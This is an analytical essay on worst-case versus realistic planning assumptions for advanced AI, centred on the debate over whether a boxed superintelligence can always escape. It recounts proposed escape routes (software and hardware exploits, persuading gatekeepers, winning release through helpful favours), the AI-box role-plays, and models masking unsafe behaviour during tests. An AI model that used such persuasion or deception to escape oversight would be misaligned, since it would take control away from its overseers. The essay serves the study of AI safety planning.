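# Worst-case and realistic assumptions in security planning for advanced AI

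## What it means to assume the worst

Security planning for advanced AI means deciding what protections to put around AI systems that may come to outthink the people running them. Some protections guard against thieves who want to copy a model, and others guard against the AI itself. The plan depends on how strong an adversary the planner assumes. Protections designed for too weak an adversary fail at the first serious test, while those designed for too strong an adversary do more harm than good or can't be built at all.

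The best-known case is the claim, debated since 1998, that a smarter-than-human AI can always escape if humans keep it confined and talk to it. Confinement, or boxing, means running an AI where it can affect the outside world only through a narrow channel. The gatekeeper is the human who talks to the AI over that channel and could let it out. Whether the claim is true is a separate question from whether a planner should act as if it were true. Cryptographers, nuclear regulators and intelligence analysts have all had to answer versions of the second question.

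### Threat models and their limits

A threat model describes who the adversary is, what it wants, what it can do and what it cannot do. People forget the last item. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a standard reference for engineers who design internet protocols, gives a threat model two purposes, which are to identify the threats that concern the designer and to rule others explicitly out of scope. Its model of the internet assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between two computers and can read any packet, delete it, alter it without detection or forge a new one. It also assumes that the two computers themselves have not been compromised.

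That leniency is deliberate. Rescorla's 2001 textbook, *SSL and TLS*, describes someone who keeps private papers in an unbreakable safe while a hidden camera films the office. Nearly every system is open to some attack of this sort, and designers who refuse to exclude any of them make no progress. He also acknowledged that excluding an attack doesn't mean it is unlikely. Protocol designers conventionally left out denial of service, where the attacker stops the two parties from communicating, because it was so hard to prevent. So a threat model may omit an attack either because its author thought it improbable or because its author had no answer to it.

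A worst-case assumption means planning as if the adversary or the circumstances were as bad as they could be within stated limits. *AgentCrypt* (2025), a paper on keeping data private when AI agents work together, makes this kind of assumption about the language model. A language model chooses each next piece of text partly at random, and the paper assumes that the adversary picks the random numbers. Because the paper doesn't restrict how the model turns those numbers into text, the adversary in effect has complete control over the model's output. The adversary cannot control the fixed checks that other software runs on the model's inputs and outputs. Without that limit, the paper could not prove that any data stays private, because the adversary could defeat the checks too.

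Every usable worst-case assumption puts some limit on what the adversary can do. Nobody plans for an adversary who can make a false theorem true or read a message that no one wrote. All plans fail equally against an AI that can do anything, so assuming such an AI gives planners no reason to prefer one plan to another, even though it sounds like the most careful assumption.

Governments limit the worst case to what is plausible. The UK government, for example, plans around "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. Officials could disagree about what counts as highly unlikely, so this limit is less clear-cut than the one in *AgentCrypt*, where the adversary either controls a piece of software or does not.

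A conservative assumption errs on the side where a mistake does less harm, and which side that is depends on the decision. For example, a high estimate of an AI model's capability is conservative when deciding how strongly to confine the model, but a low estimate is conservative when deciding whether to rely on it to spot intruders. Readers therefore need to know which decision an assumption was made for before they can judge whether it is conservative.

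A realistic assumption is the planner's "best estimate", as engineers call it, of what is true, with its uncertainty stated. This is different from planning for the average, though the two are easily confused. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) objects that most AI evaluation reports average performance, and that a system can do excellently on average and still have rare, severe failures that the average doesn't show. The paper proposes bounding both the probability and the size of the worst outcomes. It calls this a worst-case outlook, but because it considers how probable those outcomes are, it is a realistic assumption about rare events rather than a pure worst-case assumption.

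### Prediction and design requirement

"The AI will escape" can be a prediction that an AI, if built and confined, will probably get out. It can also be a design requirement to build the confinement as though the AI will try to escape and is good at it. An engineer can follow this requirement for a whole career without thinking that anything is likely to test it.

The UK government plans for a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill, though it puts the chance of such a pandemic in the next five years at only 5 to 25 per cent. The illness figure is a requirement for what the plans must handle, and the probability is a forecast. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) states that its scenarios "are not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

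If a series of confined AIs never get out, that counts against the prediction that they will escape, but much less against the requirement to guard against escape. Critics of the requirement need to show that meeting it is too burdensome or that its limits are in the wrong place. People arguing about AI confuse the two in both directions. Some show that escape is improbable and conclude that there is no longer a case for guarding against it, while others make a good case for guarding against it and come to believe that escape is probable. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010) attacks the second mistake in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, where he describes worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome "and then acting as if it were a certainty".

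### What a precaution is worth

Deciding whether a requirement is worth its cost is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a precaution costs 10 units. Without it, the planner loses 1,000 if the adversary is strong and nothing if the adversary is weak. With it, the planner loses 10 either way.

| | Strong adversary | Weak adversary | Worst outcome | Expected loss, 2% chance of strong | Expected loss, 0.5% chance of strong |
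|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the precaution | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Go without | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 5 |

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. At a 2 per cent chance of a strong adversary, going without the precaution has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. This is more than the precaution's cost of 10, so the precaution is worth taking. At 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is only 5, so it is not worth taking. The two options break even at 1 per cent, where the expected loss is 10. In general, the threshold probability is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. If the precaution worked only half the time, it would prevent a loss of 500 on average, and the threshold would double to 2 per cent.

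Minimax is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignoring probabilities. A planner who follows it compares only the figures in the "worst outcome" column, 10 and 1,000, and buys whether the probability is 2 per cent, 0.5 per cent or one in a billion.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic criticism of this rule in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). (Maximin is the same rule stated in gains instead of losses.) He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so someone who follows the rule must stay, however safe flying is and however good the Chicago job. Such a person could never cross a street either. Harsanyi thought the rule's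 basic fault was that it makes conduct depend wholly on some very unlikely misfortune, regardless of how unlikely one believes it to be. He granted that the rule sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where weighing outcomes by probability would give much the same advice. In the example above, the two methods agree at any probability over 1 per cent.

His objection is hard to answer when the planner has a probability to work with, but with AI the planner often has no meaningful one. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses situations where people can list the bad outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is, and he names artificial intelligence as a possible case. Sunstein notes that falling back on maximin is tempting in such situations.

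When important variables are missing, Sunstein (2015) recommends breakeven analysis, which works backwards from the probability at which a precaution becomes worth its cost. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 1,000 from a strong adversary. The planner then needs to know only whether the probability of such an adversary is above 1 per cent. If informed guesses run from 3 to 30 per cent, the planner can buy the precaution without resolving the disagreement. If they run from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the method does not settle the matter. One cautious option is then to apply minimax to the range of guesses by using the highest. At 5 per cent, the expected loss without the precaution is 50, so the planner buys it. If the highest guess were 0.8 per cent, the expected loss would be 8 and the planner would decline. This keeps some of the caution of minimax without letting a one-in-a-billion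 possibility decide everything, but someone has to judge which guesses are serious.

A bolder approach is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. If there are two, a strong adversary and a weak one, each gets 50 per cent and the precaution is easy to justify. But someone else might list one kind of strong adversary and 199 kinds of weak one, and the chance of a strong one would drop to 0.5 per cent even though nobody had learned anything new. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses this defect among others, and argues that no rule for choosing in ignorance can meet all of five conditions that look reasonable, even for a very simple agent. Some philosophers accept that the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided, and hold that one way of dividing them is privileged. It is hard to see what that way would be for adversaries nobody has yet met.

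A loss that cannot be recovered changes the calculation in a different way. Part of the appeal of expected loss is that losses average out over time, and an irrecoverable loss can prevent this. A planner who faces the 0.5 per cent gamble every year and never takes the precaution will lose about 5 a year on average, against 10 for the precaution, but will come out ahead only by surviving the bad years. Over a century the chance of at least one loss is about 39 per cent, and if the first loss ends the series, no later good years can offset it. Expected loss can still be calculated if the loss includes everything that would have come afterwards. If that future is worth 100,000, the probability above which the precaution is worthwhile falls from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. If the loss is treated as infinite, however, the calculation no longer works, because any probability above zero justifies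 any finite expense, and two options that each carry some tiny chance of infinite loss cannot be ranked.

Some precautions can themselves cause harm. Suppose the precaution in the example has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a loss of 1,200. Its expected cost rises from 10 to 10.12, so the threshold for taking it barely changes. But a planner who follows minimax now compares a worst outcome of 1,210 with the precaution against 1,000 without it. The planner therefore rejects a precaution that minimax previously required, whatever the probability of the loss it is meant to prevent.

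Schneier complains that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. One of his examples is the volcanic ash from Iceland in 2010. If planes fly, they may crash, and if they stay on the ground, organs will not reach transplant patients in time. Sunstein makes the same complaint about the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), an article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, he argues that the principle, taken seriously, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. In practice, people still manage to choose because they consider the worst case on only one side, usually the side they already feared.

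### An adversary that chooses

John von Neumann first proposed the rule for games against an intelligent opponent, and the statistician Abraham Wald later extended it to choices whose outcomes depend on nature rather than an opponent. Harsanyi's examples are all of the second kind: in the Chicago job example, nobody is trying to make the plane crash. An opponent who gains exactly what the planner loses will try to bring about the planner's worst outcome, so expecting that outcome is close to a realistic forecast. Most real adversaries fall between these two cases. A thief who wants a copy of an AI model, for example, has no interest in doing its owner the greatest possible damage.

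An adversary that can observe and choose complicates the calculation, however, because the probability of harm can change in response to the planner's decisions. An unlocked door may well attract a burglar, whereas a low river wall does not make the river more likely to rise. The adversary's ability also matters. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that a more capable AI with the wrong goals is better at finding the rare failures that a weaker one would miss. Because malicious threats can change much more quickly than accidents and natural hazards, the UK government assesses their likelihood over two years rather than five.

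Past evidence also counts for less when planners assume the worst. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that advanced models may mask unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, which a natural hazard such as a river cannot do. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the risks in AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, applies the point to testing. If a defence has held up against random corruption of its data, that record is some evidence that it will continue to do so, but its makers should not present the record as evidence that the defence will withstand an adversary who adapts.

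## The claim that a smarter-than-human AI can always escape

The claim goes back to the Extropians list, an email forum where futurists of the late 1990s discussed technologies that didn't exist yet. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the list as the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism, which hopes technology will carry people beyond their biological limits. In early December 1998, members were arguing about whether a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, would behave morally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known defender of the claim about escape, was more hopeful about this than he later became. Yudkowsky (1998) held that if something really was the moral thing to do, the same reasoning would bind minds greater than ours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disagreed, pointing out that some very intelligent humans are also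 very wicked. He didn't see why wickedness should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence.

If Bostrom was right, people would need some other protection, and a locked box was an obvious candidate. The economist Robin Hanson suggested raising many AIs in contained environments, watching how they treated each other, repeatedly selecting those that behaved well, and releasing them once their good behaviour looked stable. Yudkowsky answered on 9 December that anything people could safely contain "isn't any sort of AI that we need to worry about". This makes the claim true by definition, because any AI that a box holds is counted as the harmless sort, and no experience with boxes could count against the claim. It also doesn't help someone who has to deal with a particular machine and doesn't know which sort it is.

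Hanson (1998) replied the next day that "superpowers will evolve from smaller powers", and that people could try to make the smaller powers moral in the hope that those powers' descendants would inherit some of that morality.

### The exchange of December 1998

Also on 9 December, Brian Atkins asked whether the list had ever discussed secure containment. Many members seemed to think an AI would break out no matter what anyone did, which he found "a little far-fetched". Three people replied within forty minutes of one another.

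Yudkowsky argued that even the best software has flaws, noting that Sun had announced a hole in Java, which he described as a programming language designed for nothing but security. He also argued that a superintelligence that fully understood how people are persuaded could probably control them, and that it would need only one person to make an opening. He worried about hardware too, because codebreakers already used radiation to cause errors in hardened chips, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might find usable patterns in physics that looks like chaos to humans. Finally, an AI inside enough protective layers might run a thousand times slower, in which case less scrupulous groups would have an AI ten years earlier.

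On the burden of proof, he argued that someone might reasonably claim that one particular problem probably won't happen, but that no sane person would "bet the planet on everything going right". He conceded that "no matter what you do" might be extreme, and that there might be a 5 per cent chance that nothing would go wrong.

That falls short of "always", but the argument doesn't need escape to be certain. Suppose the defenders of a box are 90 per cent sure of the software, 90 per cent sure of the people and 90 per cent sure of the hardware. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, which leaves a 27 per cent chance of escape. That is too high a risk to stake humanity on the box, but it doesn't show that the AI would always escape. Yudkowsky would have had to show that at least one of the three must fail.

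The point about speed would hold even if confinement were perfect. A careful builder who assumes a very strong adversary, and does the work to protect against it, may lose the race to a careless builder who assumes a weak one. The world then has to live with the careless builder's AI. This is a good reason not to rely on confinement, but it counts equally against any other precaution that slows the careful builder as much.

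Dan Fabulich (1998) came closest to arguing that a superintelligence would always escape. Setting hacking aside, he argued that it would work out that it was in a box and that people had the power to open it. It would then need to convince only a few of them, and "eventually, it will succeed". Persuasion has received special attention in the debate ever since because it threatens every kind of box. In 2002, discussing role-plays he had set up to test the point, Yudkowsky wrote that proposals for larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, are moot if humans demonstrably can't keep the AI in.

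The claim that an AI will "eventually" be released has some sound arithmetic behind it. If each conversation carries a 1 per cent chance of release, the chance of at least one release is 63 per cent after 100 conversations and over 99 per cent after 500. But this assumes that the conversations continue and that the chance per conversation does not fall towards zero as gatekeepers learn. An owner who allows twenty conversations and then wipes the machine faces an 18 per cent chance of release, which is unacceptably high but far from certain. The risk therefore depends on how long the owner keeps talking to the AI as well as on how clever the AI is.

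Billy Brown (1998) gave six reasons for thinking that nobody could contain a superintelligence. They included the security problems of every operating system he could think of and the possibility that an AI would argue in court that it was a person held as a slave. He put more weight on the fact that he, only a human, had thought of all six in 15 minutes, and he asked what something with an IQ of 1,000 would think of.

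This is a strong argument against securing a box by listing the ways out and blocking each one, because the list will be incomplete. But it doesn't show that a way out exists. A clever prisoner thinks of more escape plans than a stupid one, but all of them fail in a good enough prison. Whether such a prison is possible depends on whether there are limits that intelligence can't get around, a question that later critics of the claim took up.

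Atkins (1998) was not persuaded that a smarter-than-human AI can always escape. He described a corporation that builds its AI in a physically secure room, cuts it off from the internet and all other computers, and imposes very strict procedures on the staff who deal with it. He thought these measures should contain the AI, barring wild discoveries in physics or a silly plot device "like on TV".

In his reply, Brown weakened his claim from saying that containment was infeasible to saying that "we can't rely on keeping it trapped". He also asked what the corporation wanted the AI for. If it wrote programs that no human could understand, someone would have to run them outside the room, and if it gave advice, someone would have to act on it. He said that a merely transhuman AI, one that thinks better than any human without being unlimited, might produce something useful, but that anything that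 came out of a superintelligence's vault would be a trap, capable of freeing the AI or destroying its keepers.

"Smarter than human" covers both transhuman AI and superintelligence, and Brown argued that disaster was inevitable only with a superintelligence. His argument also concerns usefulness, since a vault that lets nothing out may hold but leaves no reason to build the AI. The transhuman case leaves room for a middle way, which James Rogers defended on the same list two years later, in a message quoted in Fabulich (2000). Rogers had seen no convincing argument that controlled growth was infeasible, since an AI has to obey the same physics and mathematics as everyone else. He proposed hard limits on the AI's computing resources until better safeguards were ready, and he thought that an AI held below its potential would still be extraordinarily useful. His plan works only if the owners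 can tell that the AI is still merely transhuman and are willing to keep it there.

### The toll bridge

By 2001 Yudkowsky was working at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and had shifted his focus from confining an AI to the AI's own goals. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is a nearly book-length account of how to build an AI whose actions benefit people and don't harm them, however far the AI advances. It rules out any method that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, on the grounds that such methods may work well for a while but will fail utterly in the long term. Yudkowsky adds that it is "conservative" to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI. Section 2.2 explains why he puts the word in quotation marks.

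His example is a toll bridge. To be conservative about revenue, an accountant assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across, while an engineer being conservative about load assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. If the best estimate is 10,000 crossings a day, the accountant plans for 5,000 and the engineer for 100,000. Both accept that estimate, but they plan for different numbers because the accountant is worried that tolls won't cover the bridge's debts and the engineer is worried that it will collapse.

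Yudkowsky thought that people who talked about the future of AI usually made the accountant's kind of conservative assumption, because cautious forecasters avoid predicting anything too dramatic. He thought designers of a Friendly AI should make the engineer's kind instead, and he listed six pairs of assumptions, one of each kind.

| | Conservative for a forecaster | Conservative for a designer |
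|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, with human help or real-world trials | Rapid and self-directed |
| Where it starts | Near human-level intelligence | In a system without general intelligence |
| Speed | Months or years to pass the human level | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| Changes in the AI's mind that its friendliness must survive | Minor | Drastic |
| Balance of power | The AI must cooperate with humans to survive | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology and need not bargain |
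| Mistakes | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version must reach transhuman level without an unrecoverable error |

Nanotechnology here means machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. A second table adds seven more pairs. The designer should assume faulty hardware, an AI that could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried, and programmers who have made fundamental philosophical errors. The designer should also allow for many different AIs, any one of which could do severe damage. A sensible forecast would not include both these many AIs and the first table's single, all-powerful AI, but a designer can check a design against each separately.

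The argument for preferring the designer's column is that a design that works under hard conditions will also work under easier ones, but not the reverse. A bridge built for tanks can carry a minivan, and an AI that stays friendly when armed with nanotechnology will probably stay friendly when it runs a city's traffic lights. The inference is almost beyond dispute for bridges, but for AI it holds only if whatever keeps a powerful AI friendly also works on a weak one, which isn't guaranteed. For example, Yudkowsky wanted friendliness to survive hardware faults and programming errors. He expected this to be fairly easy with an AI writing the code, but allowed that it might be difficult for an AI still below the human level.

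Yudkowsky also argued from the stakes. A traffic-control AI is responsible for the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians, whereas an AI with nanotechnology could affect billions. By strict arithmetic, a 0.1 per cent chance of the larger scenario matters as much as a certainty of the smaller one, since 0.1 per cent of the world's 2001 population of about six billion is six million. He said that he was not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian and was making only the qualitative point that stakes as well as probabilities should decide which scenarios to prepare for.

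The reasoning therefore compares expected losses, so probability still matters. At a probability of 0.001 per cent, the expected loss from the larger scenario would be only 60,000 lives, and the traffic lights would take priority. The calculation also leaves out how much the preparation would help. If work on the larger scenario had a 1 per cent chance of averting the disaster, it would save 60,000 lives on average at the original odds. Work on traffic control that averted half of a loss of 6 million lives that was certain to happen would save 3 million.

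Yudkowsky warned that engineering assumptions can always be made so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. For example, if a system is stupid enough when it first starts to improve itself, he was not sure that any programming or training could give it lasting goals. He still favoured overdesign, especially where it takes very little effort, and advised designers not to give up on conservative assumptions too soon, since they may be easier to meet than expected. This advice is sensible, but it includes no rule for deciding when assumptions are too conservative.

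Assuming that nobody can constrain an AI rules out confinement from the start. This doesn't harm Yudkowsky's project, because he was designing goals. If the assumption is wrong, a designer of goals has wasted some effort making the AI friendlier than it needed to be. But someone deciding how much to spend on confinement would conclude that they should spend nothing, and if the assumption is wrong, an AI that decent confinement would have held gets out. The assumption is conservative when designing goals, but people who cite it as a reason to neglect confinement are using it recklessly.

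### Conservative and probable at once

Yudkowsky expected the first AIs to run on fairly conventional multiprocessor machines, but he thought it entirely fair to require that the method also work on irregular hardware prone to radiation errors.

He was less careful about speed and power. In section 2.3 he said he pictured an extremely powerful AI produced by an ultrarapid takeoff, partly because that was the conservative and highest-stakes assumption, but also because "it's actually the most likely scenario". His default case was a single AI that improves itself into a superintelligence, acquires nanotechnology by the fastest physically possible route, and gains potentially near-absolute physical power over the world.

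The requirement and the forecast are consistent, since an engineer can design a bridge for fifteen-ton trucks and also expect them to cross it. But holding both lets a defender who loses the argument about the forecast fall back on the requirement. Evidence for the forecast has to come from how self-improvement works rather than from the bridge analogy, and Yudkowsky did argue for the forecast from how self-improvement works.

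The same mixture appears seven years later in Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He gives three reasons for assuming that an AI's intelligence may jump by an arbitrarily large amount: the assumption is conservative, it discourages proposals to build AI without really understanding it, and large jumps seem probable to him. The second is a reason for wanting other people to assume large jumps, and it would be just as good a reason if large jumps never happened.

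He accepted that in some domains it might be safer to assume slow improvement, and there he would demand a plan that could survive an AI staying near the human level for years. This seems to apply to a plan that relies on a friendly superintelligence arriving soon to deal with some other danger. He also expected that preparing for a sudden jump would leave people better off even if the jump never came. The 1998 point about speed suggests that this holds only if the preparation doesn't delay careful builders so much that others finish first.

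### Release without persuasion

On 15 June 2001, the day *Creating Friendly AI* formally came out, members of the SL4 mailing list were discussing whether an AI could be effectively jailed. Jimmy Wales, who had co-founded Wikipedia five months earlier, imagined visiting a confined superintelligence for thirty minutes. He would have no key, so persuading him would not free it, and he would threaten to shoot its processor.

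Carl Feynman granted the point, replying that it's easy to keep an AI in a box if the object is never to let it out. But he said an effective jail also has to let the AI out at some stage, and he asked when that would be. He then told a story in which everyone is suspicious of the AI from the start. One visitor comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire. Another comes out with advice that saves her marriage, and others with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, spiritual insights that start a mass movement, and the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI never asks for its freedom and is always very nice.

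In Feynman's scenario, the requests come from the AI's visitors. The billionaire offers five billion dollars to have the AI run a mutual fund, the mathematician wants to collaborate on more theorems, and the guru's followers hold a vigil on the owner's lawn. Even if the owner refuses, the board of directors, the government, or the system administrator who has walked off with a backup tape may give in. Once the AI is loose, it soon controls billions of dollars and has the trust of thousands of people. All is well if it stays nice, but if it doesn't, nobody can stop it. Feynman concluded that no jail can hold a superintelligence for long if people outside really want to talk to it.

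Feynman believed that superhuman mind control was possible, but he left it out of his argument because some people on the list didn't believe in it. This makes the argument stronger than Fabulich's. It would apply even to an AI that was only somewhat better than humans at things humans badly want and had no plan to escape. The AI's good deeds are also poor evidence of good intentions. If a hostile AI that wanted to get out would have behaved the same way, the owners know no more about its goals after the fifth visitor than before the first.

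But Feynman's conclusion covers every jail, and the story describes only one way that things could go. The owner in the story could keep admitting visitors, have chemists test the pill, and refuse the mutual fund. Most of the petitioners want more access to the AI, and granting it doesn't have to mean ending all controls. Whether owners would keep those controls for years against that much money is a question about companies and governments, which people can study without having a superintelligence. Feynman also conceded at the start that he thought a jail nobody ever means to open would hold, so even by his own account the AI can't "always" escape. His argument does give planners a good reason to decide who may release an AI, and on what evidence, before anyone is offering five billion dollars.

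### Absolute power as a design test

In the chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky went further than assuming that an AI could get out of a box. He asked designers to imagine that it has magic, in the sense that a gun is magic to a wolf, which can't understand how the gun works or what effort goes into making one. He called absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption" that exposes broken designs. In his view, an AI that would hurt people if it had magic is wrongly designed.

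Assuming that an AI has unlimited power can't help anyone choose between ways of containing an AI, but it can separate one set of goals from another. With unlimited power, an AI that is harmless only because it is weak would do harm, while an AI that has no wish to harm anyone would do none. Yudkowsky concluded that "the indispensable protection is an AI that does not want to hurt you", and that no auxiliary defence is safe without it, though he didn't say that it should be the only precaution. This argument isn't evidence about whether a real AI would escape, because it assumes the AI's power from the start.

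If nobody knows how to build an AI that passes the test, every design fails, and the only advice left is not to build one, which Yudkowsky called excellent advice. That advice is not enough for someone who works where others have already decided to build.

Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), a wiki entry he wrote with others, asks whether an AI would stay harmless, or at least fail safely, if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. The entry compares failing this test to a bug that would blow up a rocket whenever four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the bug even if the next alignment were a century away. Designers should therefore not let an AI's safety depend on their guesses about what it can't find out or do.

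Confinement serves as a second line of defence. After first assuming that every barrier will fail, designers assume that the AI's goals have gone wrong and add barriers that should work as long as it has "realistic amounts of power" and can't break what people take to be the laws of physics. The entry calls estimating an AI's actual capabilities a reasonable project for this second step. Designers therefore plan the AI's goals for the worst case but its confinement for realistic conditions. This position is better than the blanket claim that nobody can constrain an AI, because it gives people who build the barriers a standard they could meet.

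The best-known recent version of the claim is also a prediction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if humans build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025). Supporting this prediction requires evidence about how AIs acquire their goals and how fast they improve.

In a passage quoted in Steven Adler's review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say the main difficulty is the gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to resist changes to its goals or to escape onto the internet, and "after", when it must never try to kill people because it would succeed. Hanson said in 1998 that people could work on the smaller powers while they were small. Yudkowsky and Soares now agree that the work has to happen then, but they doubt the results will last once the AI is strong. By the time anyone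 finds out, there may be no chance to try again.

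## The AI-box role-plays and what they show

In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to settle part of the argument with a demonstration. People had repeatedly told him that they would keep a transhuman AI sealed in until it convinced them it was safe, and he always answered that it would convince them whether it was safe or not. He reduced the dispute to his own claim that a transhuman AI "can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal" and his opponents' claim that they couldn't imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade them to release it once they had decided not to.

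In the AI-box role-plays, a human plays a transhuman AI, since none is available to test. The AI's player and the gatekeeper type to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may decide beforehand to believe anything, and may refuse to let the AI out for good reasons, bad reasons or none. If the gatekeeper doesn't let the AI out, the AI's player pays a small sum. Both keep the conversation secret and announce only the outcome.

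### Five games

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10, and against David McFadzean that July for $20. Both let him out. The game with McFadzean took about four hours, because the AI's player may continue past the minimum time for as long as the gatekeeper will listen. By Yudkowsky's account, McFadzean knew that Russell had given in, but didn't regard that as proof and still couldn't think of anything that would change his own mind.

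In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced the games on a mailing list on 6 July and proposed rules for anyone who wanted to repeat them. Russell and McFadzean had agreed only to the secrecy and two-hour rules, though Yudkowsky said he had voluntarily followed the other rules for the AI's side.

People then began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped.

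In total, gatekeepers released the AI in three of the five games. The games were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Yudkowsky's two losses are weak evidence that gatekeepers hold firm once real money is at stake. Both came in the three games played for larger sums, but that would happen 30 per cent of the time by chance if stakes made no difference. The opponents had also changed: in 2002 Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who wanted to use a box on a transhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine it persuading them, while the later opponents struck him as merely curious.

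### What the rules leave out

Yudkowsky's rules handicap both sides. The AI's player is under restrictions that a real AI wouldn't face. The player can't offer the gatekeeper money or anything else of real value, and can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release or by giving a simulated gift that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper has to decide voluntarily to open the box.

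The gatekeeper may not leave before the time is up, consult a friend, insist on a committee, or threaten to destroy the AI if it argues for its freedom. The AI's player decides the result of any test of the AI, such as a gatekeeper's check of a supposed cure for cancer. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI.

A company that took confinement seriously would adopt most of what the rules forbid. It would let staff end a conversation, and it would not let one person release the AI alone. The games therefore test something close to the weakest possible arrangement. Yudkowsky chose it because he was attacking a claim about one person's resolve. He listed committees of gatekeepers among the variants others might try, and said he didn't have time to run them himself.

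The gatekeeper in a game also knows that nobody will die if the box opens, and gives up only $10 or $20 by opening it. A real gatekeeper would have far more to fear from opening the box, and perhaps far more to hope for, and it isn't obvious whether the fear or the hope would be stronger.

Within days, Michael Wiik called the idea ridiculous and asked what such a test could prove, since the person playing the AI might lie, even when promising to follow the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules and must be the one to announce the release. He added that if the AI's player can get the gatekeeper to consent to a breach, that "shows something in itself".

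This answers the worry about cheating a gatekeeper who objects, but it doesn't help if the two players agree on something that could never happen with a real AI. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *about the ai box experiment*, objects that the test establishes only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message saying they let him out. Posting a message is very different from releasing a dangerous machine, and without a transcript outsiders can't tell how much the persuasion depended on that difference.

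Yudkowsky deliberately kept the transcripts secret. He expected readers to say that they wouldn't have been convinced, and thought that people who didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper would find it harder to believe themselves immune. He was probably right about how readers would react, but some of them would have been correct that they could have resisted, and keeping the transcripts secret also hides this.

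Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption software, was impressed by the games but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. They said they were firm, but he asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box. He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and supply reasons for keeping the box shut. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and said he would suggest it next time. The worst gap in the evidence is that outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers who gave in had been firmly committed or had only a weak resolve that nobody had tested. Finney's proposal would have closed that gap while keeping the game itself private.

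People other than Yudkowsky have also won as the AI. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* reports that Tuxedage, after an earlier loss, won once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* describes a loss by a software engineer, who came away believing that their mind was less defensible than they had thought. The engineer played for no money because $20 meant nothing to them. These reports make it less likely that the 2002 results depended on one man's unusual talent. They can't be used to estimate a success rate, though, because players choose which games to write up.

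Yudkowsky said he sometimes called his own AI-box games experiments, but that the results were "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### "Never" and "always"

Defenders of the games later described them as an existence proof. Their opponents had claimed that nothing anyone could type would make a determined gatekeeper open the box, and a single counterexample refutes a claim that general. Five self-selected games can supply that counterexample, even though they can't reliably show how often gatekeepers would give in. If a human can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper to open the box, a better persuader facing the same people can presumably do so at least as often.

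The counterexample holds only if Russell and McFadzean had really made up their minds. Otherwise, Yudkowsky showed only that people with weak commitments give them up, which nobody had denied. This is why Finney's question matters more than Wiik's. It seems unlikely that both were weakly committed, since they had publicly taken the opposite side, but this is a judgement about two people's states of mind.

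The claim that a transhuman AI would always get out is much stronger. It covers every gatekeeper and every arrangement of gatekeepers, so no number of wins could prove it. A single gatekeeper who held out against such an AI would refute it, but the two who held out against Yudkowsky faced a human, so they refute only the claim that a skilled human always gets out. Getting from "a human sometimes succeeds" to "a transhuman AI always succeeds" requires assuming that persuasive skill keeps growing with intelligence and that it can overcome anyone's resistance. The games provide no evidence about either assumption. Yudkowsky relied on both when he wrote of demonstrating that humans "cannot keep the AI in the box".

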